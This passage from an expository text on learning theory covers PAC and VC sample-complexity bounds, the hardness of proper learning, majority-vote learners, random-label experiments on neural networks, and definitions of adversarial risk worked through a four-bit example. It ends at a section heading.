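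The same result rules out efficient proper learning. A learner that works for every distribution must also work when D is uniform over the m strings of such a training set. If it guarantees a risk below 1/m there, its hypothesis must label every string correctly. An efficient proper learner would therefore solve the colouring problem, at least with high probability, and most computer scientists think no efficient algorithm can do that.

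An improper learner avoids the difficulty by searching a larger class. For the triangle, the consistent formula is

(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂),

which is positive when at least two bits are 1. Multiplying it out, much as one multiplies out brackets in algebra, gives

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃).

Any three-term DNF is equivalent to an AND of clauses, each an OR of at most three variables or negated variables. With n variables there are at most about (2n)³ such clauses, or 8 million for n = 100. The learner treats each clause as a new variable and runs Find-S, deleting every clause that is false on some positive example. If some three-term DNF fits the training data, the AND of the remaining clauses does too, although it may not be expressible as a three-term DNF. The class of these ANDs is larger than the class of three-term DNFs, so learning it generally takes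 more training examples.

Finding a function that fits every training label is trivial when no instance appears with two different labels, because a lookup table does it. The difficulty came from requiring the hypothesis to take a particular form.

When labels are noisy, often no monotone conjunction fits them all, and the natural substitute is the one with the fewest disagreements. Diochnos presents Angluin and Laird's proof that finding this conjunction is NP-hard, which uses almost the same strings as before. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Vertices again become positive examples and edges negative ones, but each edge's example appears n + 1 times. Getting one edge wrong therefore adds more disagreements than getting all n vertices wrong, so the best conjunction gets every edge right. It must then contain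 a variable from at least one end of each edge, which makes its variables a vertex cover. Each of these variables also makes the conjunction misclassify exactly one positive example, so minimising disagreements means finding the smallest cover. For the triangle, x₁ AND x₂ is a best answer, with two errors.

This result concerns the worst case, where samples are built to be difficult, and it does not apply to some classes. For functions that depend only on how many bits are 1, Diochnos shows that taking the majority label among the examples with each count minimises disagreements, however noisy the labels are.

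Despite this result, monotone conjunctions can be learned from noisy data. Find-S fails because one string wrongly labelled positive can make it delete a variable that belongs to the ground truth. Diochnos describes a modified learner that does not try to minimise disagreements. It draws a large sample and deletes a variable only if the statistics indicate that the variable is often 0 in truly positive instances. A variable that is rarely 0 can stay, since it hardly affects the risk.

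### Networks that fitted random labels

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed decades ago that deciding whether a neural network of just three neurons can fit a training set is NP-complete. But people who train large networks rarely meet this obstacle. In the most famous demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million) with a random one, then trained standard image classifiers with the same architecture and settings as before.

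These are some of the accuracies without explicit regularisation, meaning without the usual devices for discouraging overfitting:

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
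| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels had to be at chance level, because the labels were unrelated to the images. The training accuracy was surprising, as was how easily the networks reached it. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

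A short theorem in the same work helps explain why fitting is possible. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct points with d coordinates each. The construction projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide. It then places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each point, so the first point activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on. The output weights can then be solved for one at a time. The small Inception network had about 1.65 million parameters for its 50,000 images. Size seems to help here much as the larger class helped with three-term DNF, although the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

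With classes this rich, the version space contains networks that classify every training image correctly but do no better than chance on new ones. Restricting the class to networks of a given shape therefore cannot explain the 85.75 per cent. The explanation must involve both which consistent network the training procedure finds and the structure of real images.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for linear models, stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, tends towards the exact fit with the smallest norm if it starts from zero. The norm measures the overall size of the weights. Solving a system of linear equations gives the same fit. On MNIST this took under three minutes on a 24-core workstation and gave a test error of 1.2 per cent. But a small norm was a poor predictor of risk, since preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to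 390 and halved the test error. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related objection to newer accounts that attribute low risk to a preference for "simple" networks. They object that no theorem connects the property called simplicity to low risk, so these accounts use the word in place of an argument. That seems fair, though some such property may still be the right explanation.

Even in these experiments, the networks did not always fit every training label. With true labels and the usual regularisation, Inception V3 reached 92.18 per cent accuracy on its ImageNet training set. Its test accuracy was 77.84 per cent, 18 points higher than that of the version that fitted almost every training label.

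### Do current models reach zero training error?

Whether a model fits every training label depends mostly on how often it sees each example. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small dataset, can achieve this fit through repetition. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and Blankevoort (2026) trained Olmo3-7B, an open language model, on long worked solutions. One version made 128 passes over 400 solutions and another made a single pass over 51,200, so both processed the same number of examples. The version with repetition scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on tests of mathematics and science. Further passes stopped helping at about the point where the model had memorised its training data, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. The researchers say it is an open problem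 why full memorisation coincides with better performance.

According to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), most language models make only about one pass over the data during pretraining, the long initial phase of training on huge quantities of text. Engineers normally record the training loss on each batch before the model has learned from it, so in a single pass over data without duplicates, this loss estimates performance on new text. Measuring how well the finished model fits its training set requires running it over that data again.

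Zero error on such data is usually impossible anyway, because many documents open with the same words and continue differently. A function that predicts one next token for each context must get some of these continuations wrong, so the version space is empty however large the network is.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that as models grow, their average loss on the training data approaches their loss on passages they have memorised. In most cases, the model's top prediction was already correct for more than 80 per cent of a memorised passage's tokens by around step 5,000 of training. A pretrained model can thus reproduce some passages word for word while making many errors on the rest of its training set, so "the model fits its training data" is a poor description without a figure for how closely it fits.

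### Two meanings of "consistent"

In this subject, a consistent hypothesis is one that fits every training label. Statisticians instead call a learning procedure consistent if its risk tends to the best possible value as the amount of data grows. When labels are random, that value is the Bayes error. The procedure is often compared only with the best hypothesis in a fixed class. Sterkenburg and colleagues state a strong guarantee of this kind, in which one sample size is enough for every distribution.

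A procedure can fit every training set without being statistically consistent, or the reverse. The papaya memoriser fits every training set, but its risk stays at 1/2 however many papayas it sees, so it is not statistically consistent. In the running example with 10 per cent random label noise, a procedure that chooses the monotone conjunction with the fewest disagreements is statistically consistent. As the sample grows, its choice settles on the ground truth, whose risk is zero, even though the ground truth disagrees with about a tenth of the recorded labels. In a large sample, each of the 16 strings will appear with both labels, so no function could fit them all.

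Find-S trained on correct labels has both properties. In the running example, the superfluous variable x₃ stays in the hypothesis only until the training set includes a positive string with a 0 in its third position. A random string is positive and has a 0 there with probability 1/8, so x₃ remains after m random examples with probability (7/8)^m. After 50 examples, this probability is about 0.13 per cent, and the same holds for x₄.

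Work on adversarial examples also applies the word "consistent" to loss functions. Minimising classification errors directly is generally intractable, so practical algorithms minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, call a surrogate consistent if minimising it also minimises the classification risk. They define adversarial consistency in the same way, with both quantities computed after an adversary has moved each input. Neither definition involves a training set, so a network trained with a consistent surrogate may still misclassify some of its training examples.

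## What zero training error says about risk

If the recorded labels are correct, the misclassified set of a consistent hypothesis contains no training points. The set can still be large, as it is for the papaya memoriser. But a large random sample is unlikely to miss a given set of high probability, and the guarantees of learning theory depend on this.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose someone fixes a hypothesis before drawing any data, and its risk is greater than ε. It classifies each random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it has zero training error on m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). A hypothesis with a risk of 5 per cent has about a 0.6 per cent chance of classifying all of 100 training examples correctly.

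A learner, though, chooses its hypothesis after seeing the data, and in a large class some bad hypothesis may fit the data by luck. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If the class H contains |H| hypotheses, the probability that any hypothesis with risk above ε fits all m examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

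With that many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the version space has risk at most ε, so the bound holds whichever one the algorithm picks. Theorists call a learner probably approximately correct (PAC) if it has a guarantee of this form for every distribution and every ground truth in the class. Leslie Valiant introduced the idea in 1984. The ε corresponds to "approximately" and the δ to "probably".

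There are 2²⁰ monotone conjunctions on 20 variables, and ln(2²⁰) is about 13.86. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or 370 examples after rounding up. That is fewer than one in 2,800 of the more than a million possible strings, yet a learner trained on these examples will probably classify at least 95 per cent of new strings correctly.

The bound is conservative. In the running example, with 16 conjunctions and 50 random examples, it limits the risk to 14.8 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, whereas Find-S recovers the ground truth exactly from the same number of examples with a probability of more than 99.7 per cent. The bound is weaker because it holds for every distribution, every ground truth in the class and every way of choosing among consistent hypotheses.

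The formula depends on the logarithm of the class size, so doubling the class adds only about 14 examples at ε = 0.05. But for the class of all functions on 20 bits, it gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of possible 20-bit strings.

The formula also gives the improper learner for three-term DNFs a much weaker guarantee for the same data, although that learner runs fast. On 20 variables there are at most 3⁶⁰ three-term DNFs, and 1,411 examples suffice for that class. The improper learner instead searches the ANDs of up to 64,000 clauses, for which the formula gives about 887,000 examples, though the learner may need fewer in practice.

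The probability δ applies to the random draw of the training set, not to the hypothesis learned from it. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) warns against concluding that the chosen hypothesis probably has low risk once a particular sample has been drawn. That conclusion needs a further argument, such as that either the risk is low or something rare has happened.

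### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The formula is useless for an infinite class, such as all straight-line boundaries in a plane. For such a class, the relevant quantity is the number of different labelings it can give to a finite set of points. A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. Its VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

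Monotone conjunctions on 20 variables have VC dimension 20. They can shatter the set of 20 strings that contain exactly one 0. For any group of these strings, the conjunction of the variables on which they have their zeros makes that group negative and the rest positive. Monotone conjunctions cannot shatter any set of 21 strings, because that would take 2²¹ hypotheses and the class has only 2²⁰. Straight-line boundaries in a plane have VC dimension 3. The dimension need not match the number of parameters. Sterkenburg notes that classifiers built from the sine function with one adjustable parameter have infinite VC dimension.

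In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis, bounded the risk of every consistent hypothesis in terms of d. The proof imagines a second sample of m examples:

1. Suppose some hypothesis has a risk above ε and fits the first sample. Its misclassified set then contains at least εm/2 points of the second sample with probability at least 1/2, provided m is at least 8/ε.
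2. Pool the 2m points. However many hypotheses the class contains, their misclassified sets can pick out at most (2em/d)^d different subsets of the pool, where e is about 2.718.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. For any one subset with at least εm/2 points, the chance that all its points land in the second half is at most 2^(−εm/2).
4. Multiply the number of subsets by this chance, and double the result to allow for the 1/2 in step 1. The probability that a bad hypothesis fits the first sample is at most 2(2em/d)^d · 2^(−εm/2).

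Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in the form that Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, states. With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent hypothesis in the class has

risk ≤ 2(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / m.

For d = 20, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the VC bound requires about 9,360 examples, 25 times as many as the finite-class formula does. The VC bound is useful for infinite classes and for finite classes with far more than 2^d hypotheses.

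Expressed as a number of examples, the bound grows as (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε and applies to any consistent learner whose hypothesis class has VC dimension d. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses this version as background for learning against adversaries.

The theorem also requires the relevant sets to have well-defined probabilities. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of VC dimension one and a learner that fits every sample but is not PAC. This exception makes no difference in practice, because the condition always holds for finite or countable classes, and a computer can represent only these.

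### How many examples any learner needs

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives two lower bounds from 1989. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner, proper or improper, needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples and at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. For the conjunctions on 20 variables, these bounds are 12 and 88, so the number of examples needed is between 88 and 370.

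*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution that shows why d/ε examples are unavoidable. It covers d + 1 instances that the class shatters. One instance has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d share the remaining 4ε equally. Most examples then repeat the common instance, which adds no information. After d/(8ε) examples, the learner has seen on average at most half of the d rare instances. Because the class shatters them, the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, and if the ground truth is random, a guess is wrong half the time. The learner therefore mislabels on average at least d/4 rare instances, each with probability 4ε/d, so its expected risk is at least (d/4) × (4ε/d) = ε.

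The lower bound grows as (d + log(1/δ))/ε, while the upper bound for consistent learners has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d. For decades nobody knew whether this factor was inherent to the problem or an artifact of the proofs.

### A consistent learner that needs more examples

The risk of some consistent learners does include the extra factor. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard example. There are N equally likely instances, and the class contains every function that is positive on at most d of them. The ground truth is negative everywhere. The learner returns a hypothesis that is positive on as many instances as the class allows, excluding those it has seen labelled negative. The learner fits every training set, but as long as at least d instances remain unseen, its hypothesis is wrong on d instances.

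Seeing nearly all of N instances by random draws takes many more than N draws. After m draws, about Ne^(−m/N) instances remain unseen. The table shows the result for d = 10, with m chosen to leave about ten instances unseen.

| Instances, N | Examples, m | Learner's risk | d/m | Risk divided by d/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 10% | 4.3% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 1% | 0.22% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 69,000 | 0.1% | 0.014% | 6.9 |

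The last column grows with the extra factor, the logarithm of N/d. A learner that labels an instance positive only if that instance appears as a positive example in the training set would have zero risk in every row. Both learners are consistent, so their risks differ only because they choose differently among the hypotheses that fit the training set.

Find-S chooses well among consistent hypotheses. Its only errors are false negatives, and further positive examples can only remove some of them, so the set of points it misclassifies never grows. Hanneke (2015) proves in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that consistent learners with this property do not need the extra factor. Their expected risk is at most 68(d + 1)/m, but the constant is so large that the bound is mainly informative about the rate.

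Hanneke also determined when the tie-breaking rule cannot add the extra factor. This depends on the class's star number, which is the largest s for which there are a hypothesis h₀ in the class and s instances such that, for each instance, some other hypothesis in the class differs from h₀ on that instance but agrees with it on the other s − 1. If the star number is finite, every consistent learner's risk falls at a rate of 1/m, whatever the distribution. If it is infinite, the best guarantee that covers every consistent learner falls as log(m)/m. Thresholds on a line, which are positive to the right of some point, have a star number of 2. The functions that are positive on at most d instances have an infinite star number if there are infinitely many instances.

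The risk bound is unusually simple for one problem with more than two labels. In *Learning a Group Element from Its Action* (Li, 2026), the learner must identify a symmetry, such as an unknown shuffle of a deck of cards, from examples of where it sends particular cards. Li proves that after m random examples, every consistent learner has an expected risk of at most H/(m + 1), where H is the size of the largest set of cards in which no card's destination can be worked out from the destinations of the others. For a full shuffle of 52 cards, H is 51. The proof draws m + 1 random examples and holds out one at random. The learner can be wrong about the held-out example only if the other m do not determine its answer, and this can be true of at most H of the m + 1 examples.

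For some classes, every proper learner needs the factor of log(1/ε), no matter how it chooses among consistent hypotheses. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet and Hanneke, 2020) shows that, under general conditions, a proper learner can avoid the factor exactly when the class's dual Helly number is bounded. Classifiers with a flat boundary meet this condition, and an efficient proper learner avoids the factor for them. Avoiding it for other classes requires an improper learner.

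### Majority votes

Improper learners can remove the factor by training several consistent hypotheses on different parts of the data and taking a majority vote. Hans Simon had the essential idea in 2015. Suppose h₁ misclassifies a set E₁ of probability p, and h₂ fits m separate examples. About pm of those examples lie in E₁, and h₂ labels them all correctly, so the VC bound limits its error rate within E₁ to roughly (d/pm) log(pm/d). Multiplying by p gives the probability that both hypotheses are wrong, roughly (d/m) log(pm/d).

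The VC bound already limits p to about (d/m) log(m/d), so the remaining factor is the logarithm of a logarithm. If m is a million times d, log₂(m/d) is about 20 and log₂ of that is 4.3. Simon reduced the factor further by adding more voters, but could not eliminate it.

Hanneke eliminated it with overlapping training sets. The algorithm splits the data into quarters and makes three recursive calls. Each call keeps subdividing the first quarter and also trains all its hypotheses on two of the other three quarters. Each call leaves out a different quarter, which the hypotheses from the other two calls have fitted. Simon's argument then applies at every level of the recursion. The algorithm produces about m^0.79 hypotheses, which is 6,561 for a training set of 65,536.

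Larsen (2022) proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is just as good up to a constant. Bagging trains each hypothesis on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, then takes a vote among them. Larsen's proof requires 18 ln(2m/δ) hypotheses, or 295 for the same training set at δ = 0.01. Høgsgaard gives another optimal method, which trains on only 550d examples at a time. This saves computation when training time rises steeply with the number of examples.

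The simplest vote splits the n examples into three equal blocks, runs the same consistent learner on each, and takes the majority label of the three resulting hypotheses. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that the expected risk of this vote is at most a constant times d/n. Their high-probability bound has an extra log log factor, which they conjectured can be removed. They also studied a similar scheme of Simon's, in which the second hypothesis is trained on the first two blocks and the third on all three. For some classes, they found, this scheme cannot avoid the log log factor, even though two of its hypotheses are trained on more data.

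In June 2026 Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026), proved the conjecture. For every class of VC dimension d, every distribution and every ground truth in the class, the vote has

risk ≤ 10⁷ (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Rawal found the first proof, and the two then used a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, to look for simplifications, one of which led to the much shorter published argument.

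The bound is optimal only in how it grows. For the conjunctions on 20 variables, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it requires about 4.9 billion examples. It becomes smaller than the ordinary VC bound only when n has about six million binary digits. The constant is probably far larger than necessary, but the theorem gives no practical reason to prefer the vote to a single consistent hypothesis on a dataset of ordinary size.

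### How often two hypotheses err together

The vote is wrong on an instance only if at least two of its three hypotheses are wrong there. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are their misclassified sets, the risk of the vote is at most

D(E₁ ∩ E₂) + D(E₁ ∩ E₃) + D(E₂ ∩ E₃).

These overlaps can be very small for the bad learner in the table. With 1,000 instances and 4,600 examples, each block leaves more than 200 instances unseen. If the learner picks its ten false positives at random from those, each hypothesis has a risk of 1 per cent, but two hypotheses share only 0.1 wrong instances on average, and the expected risk of the vote is about 0.03 per cent. A learner that picks the same unseen instances whenever it can would have larger overlaps, so the proof must limit the overlap for every consistent learner.

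Let p(x) be the probability, over random blocks of m examples, that the learner's hypothesis misclassifies x. Since the blocks are independent, hypotheses learned from two different blocks both misclassify x with probability p(x)². The expected overlap is therefore the average of p(x)² over D, whereas the expected risk of one hypothesis is the average of p(x). Squaring has little effect where p(x) is near 1, so the proof has to show that few instances have p(x) near 1.

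Take the instances with p(x) > a, for some a between 0 and 1, and let β be their total probability. On these instances the average error rate is above a. But a block contains about βm of them, the hypothesis labels all of those correctly, and the VC bound therefore limits the average error rate there to roughly (d/βm) log(βm/d). Both can be true only if β is at most a constant times

(d/am) ln(e/a).

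The average of p(x)² equals the integral of 2aβ over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β and leaves ln(e/a), whose integral is 2, so the expected overlap is at most a constant times d/m, with no extra logarithm. For a single hypothesis, the average of p(x) is the integral of β alone, so the 1/a remains and logarithmic factors return.

This argument shows that the overlap is small on average, as Aden-Ali and colleagues had proved. To show that it is rarely large, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the average of its q-th power. They draw q fresh instances and consider the probability that a hypothesis misclassifies all of them. They add the instances one at a time and apply the VC argument to each, given that the hypothesis is wrong on the earlier ones. Choosing q close to ln(1/δ) then gives the high-probability bound.

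### No free lunch

All these guarantees assume that the ground truth belongs to a class of limited VC dimension. Without this restriction, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version of the no-free-lunch theorem applies to any learner whose training set is at most half as large as the set of possible instances. For each such learner, some distribution and ground truth make the risk at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though another learner would have zero risk on that problem.

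For the proof, let D be uniform over 2m instances and choose the ground truth at random from all functions on them. After m examples, at least half the instances are unseen. Their labels are independent coin tosses, so any rule is wrong on half of them on average, and the expected risk is at least 1/4. The expected risk must therefore be at least 1/4 for some fixed ground truth. The same argument applies to any class of infinite VC dimension, because such a class shatters sets of every size. Hence no sample size works for every distribution.

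Structural risk minimisation, a method of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, partly gets round this. The learner arranges its hypotheses in a sequence of classes, divides δ among them in advance, and gets a better bound for a hypothesis that appears in a small class. The conjunctions on 20 variables, for example, can be grouped by their number of variables into 21 classes, each with an equal share of δ. If the learner then finds a consistent conjunction of two variables, 258 examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. A conjunction of ten variables requires 396, more than the original 370. Sterkenburg argues that such guarantees justify trading some fit for simplicity, without assuming that the truth is simple. But if the sequence of classes is rich enough, the number of examples needed still depends on the unknown ground truth, so nobody can state it in advance.

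If the ground truth is a fixed function outside the class, the class may contain no consistent hypothesis, and the goal is then to do nearly as well as its best hypothesis. In general this takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε². For ε = 0.05, the factor 1/ε² is 400, compared with 1/ε = 20 in a realizable problem. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that deterministic labels reduce this number if no two hypotheses in the class differ on more than K instances. Leaving aside logarithms and the dependence on d and δ, the number of examples then grows as K^(1/3)/ε. Their algorithm memorises the labels it has seen, which are certain to be right again because they are deterministic, and uses a hypothesis from the class for other instances.

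### Examples that are not independent

The derivations also assume that the examples are independent draws from D. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (January 2026), Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty tested whether extra examples that break this assumption can do harm even when their labels are correct. An adversary looks at n random examples and then adds others of its choice, all correctly labelled. The learner receives the mixture in random order, and its risk is still measured on new instances from D.

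A single consistent hypothesis keeps its guarantee however many examples the adversary adds. It fits the whole mixture, including the n random examples, so the VC bound for n examples still applies.

An adversary who adds training examples can remove the advantage of majority votes. In the construction by Larsen and colleagues, the ground truth is negative everywhere, and D is uniform over a set of ordinary instances. Each group of d ordinary instances also has a special instance that D never produces. The adversary finds d ordinary instances missing from the random examples and adds several copies of that group's special instance. A consistent learner chosen to do badly labels the whole group positive when it sees the special instance. If copies appear in more than half of the subsamples, most of the voters make the same mistakes, and the vote's expected risk rises to the order of d log(n/d)/n.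 For Hanneke's algorithm, bagging and the vote of three, a constant number of added examples is enough. A second construction has the same effect on a learner that picks a consistent hypothesis at random.

The one-inclusion graph algorithm performs worse. It predicts the label of a new instance by comparing all the labelings that the class allows on the training instances and the new instance together. Its expected risk is at most d/(n + 1) on independent data, but can be 1/4 even when d = 1 if an adversary adds n examples. The original guarantee still holds if the adversary must choose its examples without seeing the random ones, so the higher risk comes from the dependence between examples, not from their unusual distribution. It is not known whether any learner can achieve a risk of order d/n against an adversary that sees the random examples.

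### Large networks

For large neural networks, the VC bound on risk usually gives no information. It falls below 1 only when there are more than about 12 training examples for each unit of VC dimension, but a class of networks that can give m training points any labels has a VC dimension d of at least m. Setting d = m in the formula gives a bound above 4.8, and risk is a probability, so it can never exceed 1 anyway.

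A sharper analysis of the same class would not help. The networks of Zhang and colleagues also fitted random labels, so a guarantee based only on the class, the number of examples and the zero training error must cover those labels too. Sterkenburg remarks that deep learning typically uses rich, generic models, which fits poorly with the advice to keep the class simple.

### Testing on fresh examples

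Researchers usually measure a network's risk on examples that were not used to train it. The hypothesis is then fixed before the test examples are drawn, so the argument no longer needs a sum over the hypothesis class. If the risk is R, the probability of no errors on N independent test examples is (1 − R)^N, which is below 5 per cent once R exceeds about ln(20)/N, or roughly 3/N. A test with no errors therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/N on the risk, which is 3 per cent for 100 examples.

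If a hypothesis makes no errors on 90 correctly labelled test examples, we can say with 99 per cent confidence that its risk is at most 5 per cent. The finite-class bound needed 370 training examples for the same figures, and it also needed the ground truth to be a monotone conjunction. The test works for any hypothesis class and any training procedure, even an unknown one. But it uses up examples that could have gone into training, and it gives no estimate beforehand of how much training data to collect.

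When there are errors, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the test error is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the risk with probability at least 1 − δ. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The small Inception network with a test accuracy of 85.75 per cent therefore has a risk of roughly 13 to 16 per cent, if the test labels are correct.

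The estimate is also weaker when a developer uses the same test set to choose the hypothesis. If the developer tries 1,000 fixed models and keeps one that makes no test errors, the derivation must again sum over hypotheses, and the 95 per cent bound rises from 3/N to about 9.9/N. If the developer designs new models in response to earlier test results, even that correction may be too small.

Demonstrating a very low risk requires a large test set. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is at most one in a million takes about three million random test examples without an error. If the misclassified set has a probability of one in ten million, a test of a million random examples will probably miss it, but an adversary who can choose the input needs to find only one of its members.

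## Three definitions of adversarial risk

An adversary who receives an instance x can replace it with any x' within the perturbation budget r. For bit strings, distance usually means the number of flipped bits, and for images it may mean the largest change to any pixel. The classifier then outputs h(x'). To decide whether the attack succeeded, researchers have compared h(x') with one of three labels: the true label of the new instance, c(x'), the prediction on the original, h(x), or the true label of the original, c(x). Diochnos and colleagues sorted the published definitions by which of these labels they use. Each risk below is the probability that an instance x drawn from D meets that definition's condition.

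| Risk | Condition on x | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region | some x' within r has h(x') ≠ c(x') | exact-in-the-ball |
| Prediction-change | some x' within r has h(x') ≠ h(x) | |
| Corrupted-instance | some x' within r has h(x') ≠ c(x) | constant-in-the-ball, robust risk |

The "ball" is the set of all instances within r of x. The names containing the word "ball" come from Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. To avoid an error, h must equal c throughout the ball under one definition, and give the label c(x) throughout it under the other. Many writers say "adversarial risk" when they mean the corrupted-instance version. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), for example, uses that version under the name "adversarial classification risk". The 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues that made adversarial examples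 famous used the prediction-change definition.

With a budget of zero, error-region risk and corrupted-instance risk both reduce to the ordinary risk, and prediction-change risk is zero.

Error-region risk has a simple geometric form. An instance x meets the condition when the ball around it contains a member of the misclassified set E, which happens exactly when x lies within r of E. The instances within r of E make up its expansion, E_r, so

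error-region risk = D(E_r).

Ordinary risk is D(E), the probability of the error set E. An adversary increases the risk by the probability that E gains when it expands, and for some distributions a small set expands to cover almost everything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same error set. It also uses the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, which Diochnos and colleagues call the error-region robustness.

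Corrupted-instance risk also involves expansions, but of the regions where h predicts each label. With two labels, it is the probability of drawing a truly positive instance within r of the region where h is negative, or a truly negative instance within r of the region where h is positive.

### One bit flip in the running example

Let the adversary flip at most one bit of a four-bit string. The ground truth is still c = x₁ AND x₂, the learned h is the AND of all four bits, and E = {1100, 1101, 1110}.

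The expansion of E has ten members, so the error-region risk of h is 10/16. These are the three strings in E, 1111, and the other six strings 0100, 0101, 0110, 1000, 1001 and 1010. From 1111, the adversary flips one of the last two bits, and h wrongly turns negative. From each of the other six strings, it flips the zero among the first two bits. The true label becomes positive while h stays negative, so the adversary causes an error without changing the prediction.

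A single flip changes h's prediction only between 1111 and its four neighbours, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, so the prediction-change risk is 5/16. Two of these changes, from 1101 and 1110 to 1111, turn a wrong answer into a right one. The string 1100 does not contribute, although h already misclassifies it, because no single flip changes the prediction there.

The corrupted-instance risk is 6/16. The three strings in E contribute without any flip, and 1111 contributes as before. The other two are 0111 and 1011, which the adversary can turn into 1111. h correctly labels 1111 as positive, but this counts as an error because the original string was negative.

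The table adds the ground truth itself, used as a hypothesis, and the rule that labels every string negative.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary risk | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth, c | 0 | 0 | 12/16 | 12/16 |
| Learned h | 3/16 | 10/16 | 5/16 | 6/16 |
| Always negative | 4/16 | 12/16 | 0 | 4/16 |

The perfect hypothesis has a risk of 12/16 under two of the definitions because one flip can change the value of c on every string except the four that start with 00. Error-region risk ranks the three hypotheses in the same order as ordinary risk, and the other two definitions reverse that order.

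No hypothesis has a lower corrupted-instance risk here than "always negative". Each positive string can be paired with the negative string that differs from it only in the first bit, such as 1100 with 0100. The adversary can present 1100 for either string in this pair, by leaving 1100 unchanged or flipping the first bit of 0100. Whatever label h gives 1100 is wrong for one of the two originals, so at least one string in each of the four pairs contributes to the risk, making it at least 4/16. The problem is realizable, since c has zero ordinary risk, but it is not robustly realizable for a budget of one flip.

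Similar pairings give the lowest possible corrupted-instance risk in much more general settings. Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extended a theorem of this kind to classes that are not equally common. The relevant distance is 2r because, if two instances are 2r apart, the adversary can move either one to the midpoint between them. Corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the two classes are at least 2r apart.

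### Parity

The ground truth c does even worse when it is a parity function, which labels a string positive if an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1. Flipping any bit in that set changes the true label. As Gourdeau and colleagues point out, c has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against itself, for every distribution and every budget of at least one flip. Its error-region risk is 0. A rule that always gives the same label has a corrupted-instance risk of only 1/2 on uniformly random strings.

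Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, works out less extreme cases for uniformly random strings and one flip. If c is a conjunction of k variables, its corrupted-instance risk against itself is (k + 1)/2^k, while the risk of "always negative" is 1/2^k, so the ground truth is k + 1 times worse by this measure. The ground truth's risk is 75 per cent for k = 2, as in the running example, but only about 1 per cent for k = 10, because few random strings are one flip away from a different true label.

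### When the definitions agree

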